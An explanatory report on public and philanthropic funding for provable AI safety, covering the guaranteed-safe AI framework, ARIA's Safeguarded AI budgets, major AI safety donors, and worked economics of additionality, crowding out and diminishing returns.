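# Public and philanthropic funding of provable AI safety: additionality and crowding

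## What do provable safety, additionality and crowding mean?

Provable AI safety is research that seeks machine-checkable mathematical guarantees about AI systems or their outputs. It builds on formal verification, the older practice of proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking every step, that a program or chip meets a written specification. Governments and philanthropists both fund this work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that backs speculative research, runs the £59m *Safeguarded AI* programme.

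When a government spends that much, a donor who cares about the same research has to ask what another pound would add. The donation might replace public money or attract more of it, and it might do more good in another field. To find out, the donor needs to know which part of the research the government is funding and what the government would do without the donation.

### Guarantees about an AI system

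Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the field its common framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that developers check new models mostly by probing them for bad behaviour, and that finding none does little to show a model is safe. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, closer to what society demands of aircraft and nuclear plants. ChatGPT illustrates the problem with testing, since it went through months of detailed evaluation and users still got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

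"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes an approach in which an AI system's safety guarantee comes from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence, ideally a proof that outsiders can check, that the system meets the specification in the world as the model describes it.

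Provable safety matters, for example, for a neural network that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a university project with ARIA funding, Great Britain must connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries to its grid within a decade. Learning algorithms could coordinate these devices, but grid operators will not adopt the algorithms without safety guarantees.

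The world model for such a controller would describe how demand varies, how much power each line can carry and what happens when a generator fails. It can give a range of possible behaviour rather than predict when each household will plug in its car. The verifier must then show that the grid stays safe for every pattern within that range.

The specification must include a number as well as a rule. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of ARIA's programme, gives a sample specification in which the probability that a person comes to harm under the AI controller, but would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing, must stay below one in 10,000. A grid operator would add limits on blackouts and overloaded lines.

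The verifier lets the controller run only if someone produces a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The textbook example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the grid a number, a little like stored energy, that keeps falling until the grid has settled. If such a function exists, the grid is stable. Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that writing one by hand for a neural network that runs a power grid may be hopeless. Ammann proposes letting AI search for it and trusting only the small program that checks the result.

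These guarantees hold only relative to the world model, which can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, a controller that acts once a minute takes 1,440 steps a day. If the error rate is at most one in 10,000 per step, the guarantee holds for the whole day with a probability of at least about 87%. At one in a million, that rises to about 99.9%. Much of the work and cost therefore lies in building an accurate model.

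Critics object that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. They are right, but writing an assumption down does not make it correct. Their reply is fairly convincing for a power grid, where engineers know the physics. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because a formal definition of "harmful" would require a very detailed model of human life.

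Dalrymple and colleagues expect that simpler parts of the framework, such as verified sensors, remote kill switches and chips that work only in permitted places, may be feasible even if the more ambitious proposals fail. A funder could then use a modest grant to buy a small guarantee that is complete in itself.

### Proofs about software that an AI wrote

The grid also needs protection from hackers. Power companies once linked their control equipment by dedicated wires, but many of those links now run over the internet. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple suggested securing these links with a formally verified firewall.

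An AI system could write both a firewall and a proof that no incoming message can make the firewall's code violate its specification. The proof would not show whether the AI itself is trustworthy, but it would not need to. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, explains that a small program can check a proof mechanically, regardless of who or what found it.

Guaranteeing how a neural network behaves while it runs the grid requires a model of the grid, whereas guaranteeing a finished piece of code requires little more than a statement of what the code may do and what an attacker can try. Dalrymple and colleagues include both kinds of guarantee in their framework, with examples ranging from medical diagnosis to translating C programs into Rust with a proof that the two versions behave alike.

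Software proofs are closer to practical use, and their main obstacle has been labour. ARIA's call cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. AI can now do much of the searching that made such proofs so laborious. The remaining weakness is the specification, because even a flawless proof does not protect a system if the specification omits a way to attack it or the hardware fails to work as expected. ARIA is therefore also paying an independent team to attack the systems that its grantees have verified.

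Public money has moved towards software. ARIA's earlier call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), excluded verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. By late 2026 ARIA was putting £22m into eight projects on proofs for software and hardware. Verifying a firewall does not show whether the AI behind it is safe to put in charge of anything, so a donor who hears that the British state now funds provable safety needs to know which kind.

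### What a gift adds

Suppose a laboratory needs £1m to build a verifier for grid controllers. A government agency and a donor with £1m to give are both considering its application.

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without a given funder's money. Measuring it means comparing the outcomes with and without the gift. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising spending proposals, applies the same comparison to public money. It requires every shortlist to include "business as usual", the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. The donor's £1m is wholly additional if the agency was going to turn the laboratory down, because business as usual would then mean no verifier. The gift adds nothing if the agency was going to pay in full, since the verifier would have existed anyway.

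Crowding out occurs when one funder's money causes another to give less to the same work. In this example, the agency sees that the laboratory has its £1m and keeps its own money. The donor usually cannot be sure what the agency would have done without the gift. If the donor thinks there was a 60% chance that the agency would have made the grant, then on average £600,000 of the gift replaces public money and £400,000 is new to the laboratory. The displacement share is the fraction of the gift that another funder's withdrawal offsets, which here is 60%.

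*Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains how GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, makes estimates of this sort. GiveWell estimated a chance of about 70% that one more programme of preventive malaria medicine would go unfunded without the charity Malaria Consortium. It estimated only about 40% for one more distribution of bednets without the Against Malaria Foundation, because more funders are ready to pay for nets. GiveWell concedes that these numbers involve more guesswork than most of its analysis. But ignoring displacement is hardly safer, because it amounts to guessing that displacement is zero.

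If a donation displaces £1m of an agency's funding, the agency will spend that £1m on something else, which is what the donor has in effect funded. GiveWell therefore estimates both the chance that a government would have paid and the value of what it does with the money instead. If the agency's next choice is another good safety laboratory, the field loses little even when crowding out is complete. But if the £1m goes back to the Treasury, which spends it on a bypass, the donor has in effect paid for a road instead of AI safety.

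Crowding in is the opposite effect: one funder's money causes another to give more to the same work. For example, the agency might set a matching condition, promising the laboratory £500,000 if it raises £500,000 elsewhere, so that a donor's gift of £500,000 brings in the same amount from the state. Economists and charities use the term "leverage" for the money that a gift attracts. Crowding in can also happen without a formal condition, since a donor may pay for a pilot that persuades the agency the method works. GiveWell considers this a plausible role for philanthropy, although its numerical model leaves out such long-run effects.

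Leverage is easy to overrate because the money a grant attracts had other uses. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, makes this point about organisations that raise funds for others. If a $10 grant to a fundraiser leads people to give $20, part of the $20 may displace other donations, and all of it would have gone somewhere else, perhaps to another charity or into savings.

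Private and government funding can each crowd the other out or in. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* discusses whether a gift displaces money that a government had planned to spend, or makes other funders more willing to contribute. Similarly, a new government programme may lead private donors to give less because they think the state is already dealing with the problem, or to give more because they think the field has become respectable.

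Marginal value is the good done by the next pound, as opposed to the average pound already spent. The laboratory's first £1m buys a verifier, but a second £1m might buy only refinements. A funder who judged the second gift by the results of the first would expect too much, a mistake that Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* warns against. An organisation has room for more funding as long as the next pound would do enough good to meet the funder's standard. Returns need not decline smoothly. If a half-built verifier is useless and the laboratory has raised £900,000 of the £1m it needs, the last £100,000 is worth more than any earlier £100,000.

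The gift also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the money. The donor could instead spend the £1m on a team that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. If that team would do more good with it, the gift to the laboratory is a mistake, even if it is additional because no government would ever have paid for the verifier. Sometimes a project lacks other funders because it is weak.

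*The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, an essay on charity funding, argues that impact depends largely on what the donor would have done otherwise. Its author has worked at charities that often got 80% or more of their income from a single funder. When a few careful donors hold most of the money, a project that wins a grant probably takes it from another decent project, so the gain is only the difference in value between the two.

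### Three answers about public money

Suppose now that the agency does pay the laboratory its £1m. Three things might follow for the donor.

The donation may become redundant. The laboratory has what it needed, and a further gift would buy little.

Public money may also raise the marginal value of private money, even without a matching condition. Once public money has paid for a verifier, a private grant of £50,000 could pay a researcher to adapt it to the water network. The same grant would have achieved nothing before the verifier existed.

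Alternatively, public money may free the donation for other work. The donor had set aside £1m for the laboratory and can now spend it on work that no government will fund. Redundancy also arises because the state has covered the cost, but it concerns only a further gift to the laboratory, while this answer concerns the donor's whole budget. How much the donor gains depends on the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the money.

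Different answers can hold for different projects within provable safety, since they are at different stages and have different funders. The project list for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names 22 teams working on mathematical theory. A donor who had planned to pay for exactly that work may find that the gift is redundant and the money can be spent elsewhere. The programme is also building open-source tools, and Ammann counts their future maintenance, documentation and governance among its unsolved problems. A private grant to maintain the tools could be worth more because the state paid to build them.

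ARIA paid for pilot projects on grid controllers, including the one at Oxford, and then cancelled the larger round that was to follow. A donor who took up this work would displace no money from that round and could build on test problems and software that the public has already paid for.

The answers can also change over time. ARIA's programme is due to end at the close of 2027. Funding the theorists may look redundant while their contracts last, but the same gift made a year later may be wholly additional.

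## Who pays for provable safety, and how much?

The best-documented funding for provable safety is ARIA's £59m. Ammann, who directs the programme, says the money covers mid-2024 to the end of 2027. That averages about £17m a year. Philanthropists were on course to give more than $1bn to AI safety in 2026 alone, but it is unclear how much of that goes to provable safety.

Most of the public figures for ARIA are budgets, meaning money it has set aside. An award is money promised to a particular team, and spending is money paid out. A budget can be much larger than what a funder ends up spending. In April 2025, for example, ARIA budgeted £18m for a single machine-learning organisation, but it later cancelled the award.

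### How ARIA divides its £59m

ARIA announced a separate budget for each part of the programme, including £14.2m for the software platform on which people and AI systems will write models and check proofs. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), a notice for applicants, the work would last 27 to 30 months, but ARIA would decide after the first 12 whether each project should continue. Even a signed award may therefore not be spent in full.

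ARIA set aside £5.4m for pilot projects in areas such as energy and medicine, and hoped to fund about ten teams. It funded nine, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The average award was therefore at most £600,000. One of the nine teams was HASH, a start-up that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

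| Work | Budget when announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year | ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards and ended up with 22 teams |
| Software platform and interfaces | £14.2m | ARIA expected to fund 3 to 6 teams |
| Social and legal questions | £3.4m, plus £1m for a second phase | ARIA planned for 2 to 6 teams, working for up to 18 months from March 2025 |
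| Machine learning | £1m for planning, £18m for the main award | ARIA cancelled the main award and moved the £18m to tooling |
| Applications in physical systems | £5.4m for pilots, £8.4m for a second phase | Nine teams ran pilots, and ARIA dropped the second phase |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | ARIA awarded £22m to eight projects |

These lines do not add up to ARIA's stated total of £59m. The budgets in the original plan came to about £55m, even counting only one year of theory. Replacing the dropped £8.4m with the £22m for cybersecurity takes the sum above £68m. Either some lines came in well under budget or part of the £22m comes from somewhere else. The table records what ARIA announced at each stage, so it can't be used to work out exact shares.

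ARIA's programme has moved towards software. ARIA originally planned to spend £13.8m on applying guaranteed-safe AI to physical systems such as power grids. It kept only the £5.4m for pilots, and the cybersecurity awards are about four times that amount.

The cybersecurity round also grew. The £20m figure comes from *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA essay that introduced the call. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the notice for the first round, invited three to six teams to build verified software for £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one team to attack that software for £2m to £3m. ARIA then funded eight projects at an average of £2.75m, or about £22m in total.

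In September 2026 ARIA reopened the call for more builders. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October as the next deadline and 30 November as the date for notifying applicants. ARIA expects to fund only a few more projects this way and has warned that it may fund none in a given round.

For a donor, ARIA's remaining money matters more than the headline total. By May 2026, according to Ammann, ARIA had committed all of its money for tooling, which includes the theory, and had money left only for applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed by September. So in late 2026 the programme was still open to a company with security software to verify, but not to a mathematician with a new idea about certificates. Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

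Spending is also likely to be well above the yearly average in 2027, just before it stops. The first cybersecurity projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. If all eight finish when the programme does, ARIA will pay out £22m in about 16 months, or close to £17m a year for cybersecurity alone.

### Other public money

The American government has funded related work for longer. Ammann's model for the cybersecurity projects is HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Testers mounted sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, and the programme's verified components, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood them. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, has also supported work on safe learning systems, partly with philanthropic money.

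ARIA's £59m is therefore a minimum for public spending on provable safety, and the American total could be larger. Any total would depend on what counts as AI safety. A strict definition would exclude HACMS, which dealt with conventional software, even though ARIA's newest projects build directly on its results.

In its biggest recent announcement on AI safety, the British government promised an additional £120m for AISI, the state institute that tests advanced AI models (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 24 October 2026). The money is for testing, research and technical standards. Some of it could reach provable safety, since AISI also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, but none is known to be set aside for that purpose.

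The same package contains £70m for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60m for a "National Cyber Shield". Most of this would pay for finding flaws and defending against attacks rather than for proofs. A verification company might win a grant from the £25m of shield funding reserved for British AI and cybersecurity innovators.

The word "verification" in a government announcement can also mislead. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised support for "AI verification", with details to follow. The government meant checking claims about how an AI system was developed and tested, which need not involve mathematics. ARIA also funds other kinds of verification. Its *Opportunity seeds* describes grants of up to £500,000 outside its main programmes, and eleven of them concern the physical world, for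 example markers printed deep inside a component to prove where it came from. Counting all this as funding for provable safety would greatly overstate the British state's support for the field.

### What philanthropists give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates private funding for AI safety. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its published grants for AI safety in 2025 came to about $400m.

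Among the other large funders, Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expected to make its first AI safety grants in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit interested in preventing the misuse of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gives mostly to academics.

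| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | An outside estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | A guess, based on its plan to give $1bn to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Its own plan, which may include other causes |
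| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | The middle of its planned range of $20m to $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | An outside estimate |

The table adds up to about $535m for 2025 and $1.75bn for 2026. Smaller funds would add a few tens of millions. Giving surely rose, but it probably did not triple as these totals suggest, because the 2025 figure for Coefficient covers only the grants it has published, while the 2026 figure is an estimate of all its AI safety giving.

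The total for 2026 may be too high for two other reasons. It counts some dollars twice, because funders give to one another and Longview recommends grants that other people pay for. It also counts the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, which includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, areas that many donors would not call AI safety.

A stricter estimate, which counts only grants to AI safety nonprofits, comes to about $1.6bn for 2026. Of that, $1.2bn is from Coefficient and $400m from everyone else, compared with $750m from everyone else in the table. The two estimates are closer on the total than on how much each funder gives. The evidence available in late 2026 doesn't justify a more precise total than "between $1bn and $2bn". These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety research and what venture capitalists invest in verification start-ups.

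Philanthropic money for provable safety is much harder to identify, because the big funders report their grants under broader headings, such as Coefficient's fund for "navigating transformative AI". Tallinn's published priorities include safety specifications for AI and safety controls built into hardware, both of which belong to guaranteed-safe AI. But they also include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and certification for data centres, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35m cannot all be counted as funding for provable safety. Schmidt Sciences made 27 grants for AI safety in 2025, worth about $10m in total. Even if all of them had been for provable safety, they would have come to less than half of ARIA's yearly average.

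### Is the state the large funder?

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120m for AISI into $161m in October 2026. At that exchange rate, ARIA's whole programme is worth about $79m, or roughly $23m a year. Philanthropic giving to AI safety, at $1.6bn, is about 70 times that annual figure. Counting only Coefficient's $1bn, the ratio is still more than 40 to one.

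This compares private funding for all of AI safety with public funding for one part of it. Philanthropists would match ARIA if 1.4% of their $1.6bn went to provable safety, but the published figures don't show whether they give more or less than that. So ARIA could well be the largest funder of provable safety but a minor funder of AI safety as a whole.

A fairer comparison would set all British public money for AI safety against all the philanthropy. Even if AISI spent its extra £120m in a single year, which is unlikely, that and ARIA's average would total about $184m, or 11% to 12% of the $1.6bn in philanthropy. Philanthropists therefore seem to outspend the British government by a wide margin, although the total excludes AISI's existing budget. It also excludes every other government, so it does not show that philanthropists outspend governments worldwide.

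Coefficient alone could pay for an average year of ARIA's provable safety programme with about 2% of the roughly $1bn that outsiders expect it to give to AI safety in 2026. Discussions of crowding usually start from a different case, in which the state pays for most of the work and charity adds a little. A donor to cancer research, for example, can reasonably treat the government's budget as given. If provable safety gets little private money, it is hardly because philanthropists cannot afford it. They may think other work is better, or they may be leaving provable safety to ARIA because ARIA already funds it.

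ARIA is enormous compared with a donor who has £50,000 to give, and Coefficient is far larger still. For a project that donor is considering, the most important alternative funder may therefore be another philanthropist rather than the government. Anyone who estimates a displacement share from ARIA's plans alone could miss most of the displacement.

### The money from AI companies

Private giving could soon be much larger. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to good causes and that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their own. The company's pledge alone is worth $75bn at the listing price, and 0.1% of that would almost pay for the whole of ARIA's programme.

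However, little of the 5% may go to AI safety. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic intends to keep much of its safety research inside the company and use the new fund for other kinds of giving. It has named dealing with the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use. Safety researchers probably have a better chance of getting money from the founders and staff. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching scheme, and for early hires the company added three dollars for every dollar they gave.

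An informal estimate from 2026 is that about 7% of Anthropic's value will eventually go to AI safety. It assumes that founders own about 10% of the company and will give roughly a sixth of that to worthwhile safety work, that staff own about a quarter and will give a seventh of theirs, and that a few investors are AI safety philanthropists. At the listing price, 7% is worth $105bn. These fractions are all guesses, and the expected donors could change their minds or the shares could collapse. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the total would still be more than 100 times the cost of ARIA's programme.

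Wealth on this scale can take a long time to become grants. Olson puts the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130bn. The foundation is expected to give $250m to AI safety in 2026, about 0.2% of that. If Anthropic's shareholders gave away their $105bn at the same rate, AI safety would gain about $200m a year, less than Coefficient already gives.

Anthropic's founders and staff will probably be free to sell shares by the middle of 2027, and ARIA's programme ends that December. The largest wave of private money so far could therefore arrive just as Britain's main public funding for provable safety runs out.

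## How is the value of one more philanthropic pound worked out?

A foundation that hopes for a share of Anthropic's new wealth has to estimate what another pound spent on provable safety would achieve. Few of the necessary numbers exist, so any worked example has to use illustrative ones.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose that provable safety receives £5m a year and that the next pound would do 10 units of good, measured in whatever the donor cares about. A common assumption is that total good, V, grows with the logarithm of total funding, F, so that V = k ln F, where k is a constant. The value of the next pound is the slope of that curve, k/F. A government programme that raises F from £5m to £25m therefore cuts the value of the next pound to a fifth, from 10 units to 2.

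The government's extra £20m still did about 80 million units of good, an average of 4 per pound. But a donor who used that average to predict the value of the next pound would expect twice as much good as it would do.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* argues that benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of spending. It considers a research field with many unrelated problems, where about as many cost £10,000 to solve as cost £100,000 or £1m. If the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones, each tenfold rise in spending produces roughly the same extra benefit. Cotton-Barratt also used a spreadsheet to model researchers working at once on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, marginal value fell to about a quarter of its starting level, compared with a fifth under an exact logarithm.

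The assumption is weakest near the beginning or end of a field, and it fails when one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Both exceptions could apply to guaranteed-safe AI, because the field is young and much of its value may depend on whether anyone finds a practical way to verify a large neural network.

The result also depends on whether "funding" means one year's budget or everything that has gone into the field so far. Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns the total. If provable safety had already absorbed £50m, a year at £25m would bring the total to £75m, while a year at £5m would bring it to £55m. The next pound would then be worth about 27% less at the higher budget, rather than the 80% less given by annual budgets alone. Using annual budgets makes more sense if the field is limited by how many good proposals researchers can write in a year.

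In some fields, marginal value falls more slowly as funding grows. A more general formula makes it proportional to F^(−η), where F is funding and η = 1 gives the logarithmic case. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used η = 0.375 for GiveWell's grants in 2021. At that value, if funding rises fivefold, the next pound is worth 55% of what it was before. The essay derives η from how much opportunities vary in quality. If their quality follows a power law, η is small when most of them are similarly good, because a funder who has paid for the best can move on to others nearly as good.

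In a comment on the essay, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards the logarithm for research breakthroughs, but thought grants might be different, since a funder who advertises will find plenty of mediocre research to support. For provable safety, the steeper curve seems right for theory and the gentler one for software proofs, because many important programs remain to be verified and the hundredth may be worth nearly as much as the tenth.

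### When public money makes private money more useful

The logarithm treats all pounds as interchangeable, which is wrong if the government and donors pay for different things that work only in combination. Suppose the government spends A on tools for writing and checking proofs, while donors spend B on people who write specifications for power grids and hospitals. A simple formula for the value V of their combined spending is V = k√(AB), which is zero if either side spends nothing.

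The value of the next donated pound is then (k/2)√(A/B), so it doubles if the government quadruples A. For example, with A at £4m, B at £1m and k at 10, the next pound for specifications produces 10 units of good. With A at £16m, it produces 20. If donors respond by quadrupling B as well, it falls back to 10.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an invented example from public health. A government spends $60m on vaccination in an Indian state of 10 million people and reaches 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raise the rate to 35%. The charity has bought 500,000 vaccinations at 20 cents each, but its reminders would have been useless without the government's clinics.

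The choice of formula can matter more than the numbers in it. If public money grows fivefold, the value of the next private pound falls to 20% of its old level under the logarithm but rises to 224% under the square root. ARIA's £59m total doesn't show which formula is closer to the truth. The logarithm suits a gift for more theory, while the square root suits a gift for specifications that people can test on ARIA's platform, provided the platform works and outsiders can use it.

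### Projects that need a minimum sum

Both formulas assume that value changes gradually with funding, but a research team's output changes in steps. If a verification team needs £1m before it can finish anything, a gift of £50,000 achieves nothing unless it brings the total to £1m.

The donor usually doesn't know how much others will give. Suppose the project costs £1m and would do 3 million units of good if finished, or 3 per pound. The donor thinks other funders will give between £500,000 and £1.5m in total, with every amount equally likely. A £50,000 gift is decisive if that total falls short of £1m by no more than £50,000, which has a 5% chance of happening. The gift's expected value is therefore 5% of 3 million units, or 150,000, which is 3 per pound given.

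So a donor who knows very little can reasonably use the average, but a phone call to the team might reveal that the gift is worth either 60 units per pound or nothing.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators ignore thresholds. They are criticising effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. They describe a farmer with a rock that takes two people to lift. One worker can't lift it alone, so a farmer who judged the next worker by the last one would never hire a second. They say evaluators make the same mistake when they predict the return on the next dollar from past returns. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* also questions the movement's assumption that returns diminish.

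The charge is only partly fair to GiveWell, which assesses future grants one by one. It is stronger where nobody knows the threshold for success. Côté and Steuwer contrast a water treatment plant with a campaign against a harmful custom. The plant is useless until someone covers its fixed costs, but engineers can estimate those costs. The campaign succeeds only when enough people abandon the custom, and nobody knows how many that is. Such customs can end suddenly, as footbinding in China did within a generation after lasting a thousand years.

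Provable safety has both kinds of threshold. Funding a team's payroll is like funding the water plant. Persuading regulators or chip makers to demand proofs is more like the campaign, and years without progress would not show that funding it for another year would fail.

### Room for more funding

GiveWell deals with uneven returns by estimating the value of particular grants rather than whole organisations. GiveWell (2021) generally defines a funding opportunity as one programme in one country. In its example, $1m of bednets for the areas with the most malaria would save 200 lives at $5,000 each, and another $2m for less affected areas would save 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average over the $3m is about $6,700 per life, but anyone who gives after the first $1m has arrived pays $8,000.

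GiveWell also has to forecast other people's gifts. Suppose a malaria charity would spend its next $5m in Burkina Faso and the following $5m in Chad, where GiveWell estimated in 2024 that the same programme did about half as much good per dollar. If GiveWell expects $7.5m from other donors, it assumes an extra dollar would be spent in Chad, even if none of the $7.5m has arrived.

Donors who accept less value per pound can usefully give more. In the logarithmic example, a donor who requires at least 4 units per pound will support the field until it has £12.5m a year, while one who requires only 2 will continue until it has £25m. If a state programme supplies £17m, about what ARIA spends in an average year, the first donor will give nothing and the second will give up to £8m. With the gentler curve, halving the required value per pound would increase the sum a field could use more than sixfold.

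Funders change their bars as they get richer. In 2025 Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing only slightly, to about 2,000 times its benchmark, partly because its staff had found new areas where money did a lot of good. *Despite billions of extra funding* argues more generally that returns fall more slowly if funders keep discovering opportunities.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving halved the bar to about 1,000 because it expected far more money to become available. It also chose to spend sooner because grantees need time to hire staff and make bigger plans. Its bar for AI safety does not have to move with its bar for health. But if Anthropic's founders give as much as they have promised, a verification project that no funder wanted in 2025 could win a grant in 2027 without having improved.

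### What displaced money does next

A donation may also change what other funders do. Let m be the value of a pound that reaches the field, f the displacement share, and d the value of a pound in whatever use the other funder chooses instead. The net value of a donated pound is

(1 − f)m + fd.

With m = 10 and f = 0.5, half of each donated pound is new money for the field and half goes, in effect, to the other funder's next choice. If that choice is worth 2 units per pound, each donated pound is worth 6 units. If it is worth 12, each donated pound is worth 11, which is more than the 10 it would be worth without displacement.

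| Displacement share (with m = 10) | Displaced money worth 2 | Worth 10 | Worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| All | 2 | 10 | 12 |

When d equals m, displacement makes no difference. The further apart d and m are, the more important it is to estimate f accurately.

A value of 11 is not by itself a reason to give, because the same pound would do 12 units of good if the donor could pay for the other funder's next choice directly. The indirect route makes sense only if the donor can't do that, perhaps because the work takes place in a government laboratory that doesn't accept gifts.

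When several funders might step in, each has its own f and d. Suppose a verification team has a 20% chance of getting the money from a government agency, whose next choice is worth 3, and a 50% chance of getting it from an AI safety foundation, whose next choice is worth 9. A gift to the team is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 9, or 8.1. The gift has a 70% chance of displacing other money but loses only 19% of its value, because the most likely alternative funder has similar aims.

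Founders Pledge uses an extreme version of this assumption in one of its models, which treats all funders as wanting the most impact and agreeing on how cost-effective their options are. This describes some foundations reasonably well but fits the Treasury poorly.

A funder's past behaviour gives some idea of d. In 2024 GiveWell estimated the value of displaced Global Fund money by studying how the Global Fund, a large international health funder, had reallocated unused grants. A donor could apply the same test to ARIA. ARIA moved the £18m from its cancelled machine-learning award to tooling, so the money at least stayed in the programme.

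Leverage is calculated in the same way, with the sign reversed. If a donated pound attracts ℓ pounds from another funder, it is worth m + ℓ(m − d). In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1m on bednets and the Gates Foundation adds $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The charity's decision is worth $1.2m of bednets, although $1.4m is spent on them. If the Gates Foundation had taken the money from something better than bednets, the leverage would have done harm.

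So attracting money from a funder whose spending would otherwise do little good can be very valuable. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* argues that persuading a conventional foundation to fund something slightly better can do as much good as improving an excellent charity's campaigns.

### How GiveWell counts other people's money

GiveWell took years to arrive at this way of counting. GiveWell (2011) counted every cost equally, whoever paid, so it did not treat other funders' contributions to two charities as a discount for donors. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms, had received free drugs and suggested that $1 in donations therefore bought more than $1 of treatment. The Against Malaria Foundation paid only for nets and required its partners to find the money for shipping and distribution.

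Over the next few years GiveWell began to discount some of these costs. It counted teachers' time at half its value and left out what drug companies spent on donated pills, because those resources would probably have done less good elsewhere. It also lowered its estimate for the bednet charity after finding that other funders had paid for some of the distributions the charity had considered but not funded. By the end of 2016 the model contained a handful of ad hoc adjustments that were hard to find and check.

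In 2017 GiveWell replaced them with explicit estimates of leverage and displacement for every charity it recommended.

GiveWell illustrates its change of method with an example in which a charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 on handing them out. The pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. If all costs count equally, each life saved costs $10. A second method counts the government's $5,000 as only $2,500, because the government's alternative use of the money was half as cost-effective, and this lowers the cost to $7.50 per life. GiveWell's newer method counts only the charity's $5,000 and subtracts the 250 lives the government would have saved, which leaves 750 lives at about $6.67 each.

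The newer method is the right one for a donor, because it compares the world with and without the gift. Using it, GiveWell estimated that the worm charity was twice as cost-effective as when all costs counted equally, since governments and drug companies paid about 60% of the costs of its programmes. The estimate for the bednet charity fell by 20%, since GiveWell expected the charity to crowd out other funders.

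Displacement can also make a donation for the same treatment worth more in one place than in another. GiveWell estimated a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for preventive medicine in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, if GiveWell did not, and a 65% chance in Togo. It estimated that the Global Fund's displaced money would achieve about 14% of what it would in the malaria programme. If that figure holds for both funders, a donated dollar keeps about 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. Overall, GiveWell estimated that donations were worth about 30 times as much as cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times as much in Togo, so displacement explains much, but not all, of the difference.

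GiveWell publishes ranges to show how uncertain these guesses are. It has also occasionally checked whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. A similar check would take little effort for provable safety, since someone could ask the nine teams that ran ARIA's pilots what happened to their work after ARIA dropped the second phase.

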